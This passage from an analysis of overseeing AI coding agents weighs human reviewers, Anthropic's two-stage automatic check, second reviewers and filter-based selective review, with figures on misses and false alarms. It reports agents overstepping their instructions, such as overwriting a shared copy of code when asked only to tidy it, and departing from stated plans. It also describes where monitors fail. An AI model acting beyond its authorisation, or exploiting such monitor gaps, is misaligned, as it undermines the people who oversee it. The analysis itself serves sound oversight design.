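Activity alone does not ensure good oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect. But when people dealt with the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who measured oversight by clicks or keystrokes could reward the wrong people.

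Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction at important points, so that a reviewer has to stop and think. An extra confirmation button would probably fail, because people would press it as automatically as the first one or switch it off. If the reviewer instead had to state which files a command will delete, answering without thinking would be harder. This would also take much longer, so it is practical only for a few actions.

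### Automatic alerts

Bainbridge argued that an alarm, not a person, should watch for rare faults, and Anthropic's comparison supports her. The company's automatic check runs a quick filter, then a slower stage that re-examines whatever the filter flagged. In tests on real actions, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

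In the worked example, the full check would catch about 8.3 of the ten harmful actions and raise 40 false alarms, with no human labour. But that catch rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to tidy up some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite a shared copy of it.

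The check uses computing time, and every false alarm interrupts the agent's work. People may also treat anything the check allows as safe. In the laboratory study, checks that passed did not protect people from the hidden defects and may have reassured them.

Auto mode also recreates Bainbridge's takeover problem. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge an unusual situation after a long stretch without following the work closely. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

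### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 15% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, 2.25% of harmful actions get past both of them (0.15 × 0.15). Together they catch 9.8 of the ten harmful actions on average, compared with 8.5 for one reviewer.

But some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose that eight of the ten are so obvious that every reviewer catches them, and that each reviewer has only a 25% chance of catching each of the other two. One reviewer still catches 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 on average. Two reviewers both miss a given hard action 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time, so together they catch only 8.9 on average. The second reviewer adds 0.4 catches instead of 1.3.

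In general, if two equally good reviewers find the same actions difficult:

chance that both miss = m² + v

Here m is the average chance of a miss, and v is the variance of that chance across actions. In this example m² is 0.0225 and v is 0.09, so shared difficulty accounts for most of the joint misses.

In Anthropic's test, the human testers and the automatic check also tended to miss the same commands. The automatic check missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding the testers' refusals to the automatic check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

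A second human reviewer doubles the labour and, if either person's flag counts, nearly doubles the false alarms, to about 400. Each reviewer may also take less care because the other is there. The EU requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately, which keeps one from copying the other, but the same resemblance may still fool both. A second reviewer should help more if they have different expertise from the first or see different information, such as the effects of a command rather than its text.

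### Fewer, better-chosen reviews

In the grading workshops, people often began by checking every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI system's known weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, so the workshops are evidence only about motivation.

The numbers are more encouraging if Anthropic's quick filter selects which of the 10,000 actions a person reviews. At the rates above, it would send the reviewer about 850 harmless actions and 9.3 harmful ones.

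| | Review everything | Review what the filter flags |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to review | 10,000 | About 860 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Harmful actions caught at an 85% hit rate | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| False alarms at 2% | 200 | 17 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1 in 25 | About 1 in 3 |

The reviewer catches slightly fewer harmful actions while doing less than a tenth of the work. Using some of the saved time to look longer at each flagged action could more than make up the difference, since a hit rate above 91% on those actions would catch more than reviewing everything at 85%. The higher prevalence of harmful actions among them should also help. Reviewing flagged actions seems the most promising use of a person's attention, although the calculation assumes that the reviewer does at least as well on them as on actions in general.

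People also make fewer decisions if they review an agent's plan instead of each command, but the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

The greatest risk of selective review is that nobody looks at what the filter lets through. Checking a random sample of those actions works only for common errors. In this example, the filter passes more than 9,000 actions, of which fewer than one on average is harmful, so a sample of 500 would almost certainly contain no harmful actions. To measure what the filter misses, the developer would have to plant harmful actions in its input, using kinds that the filter's designers have not seen.
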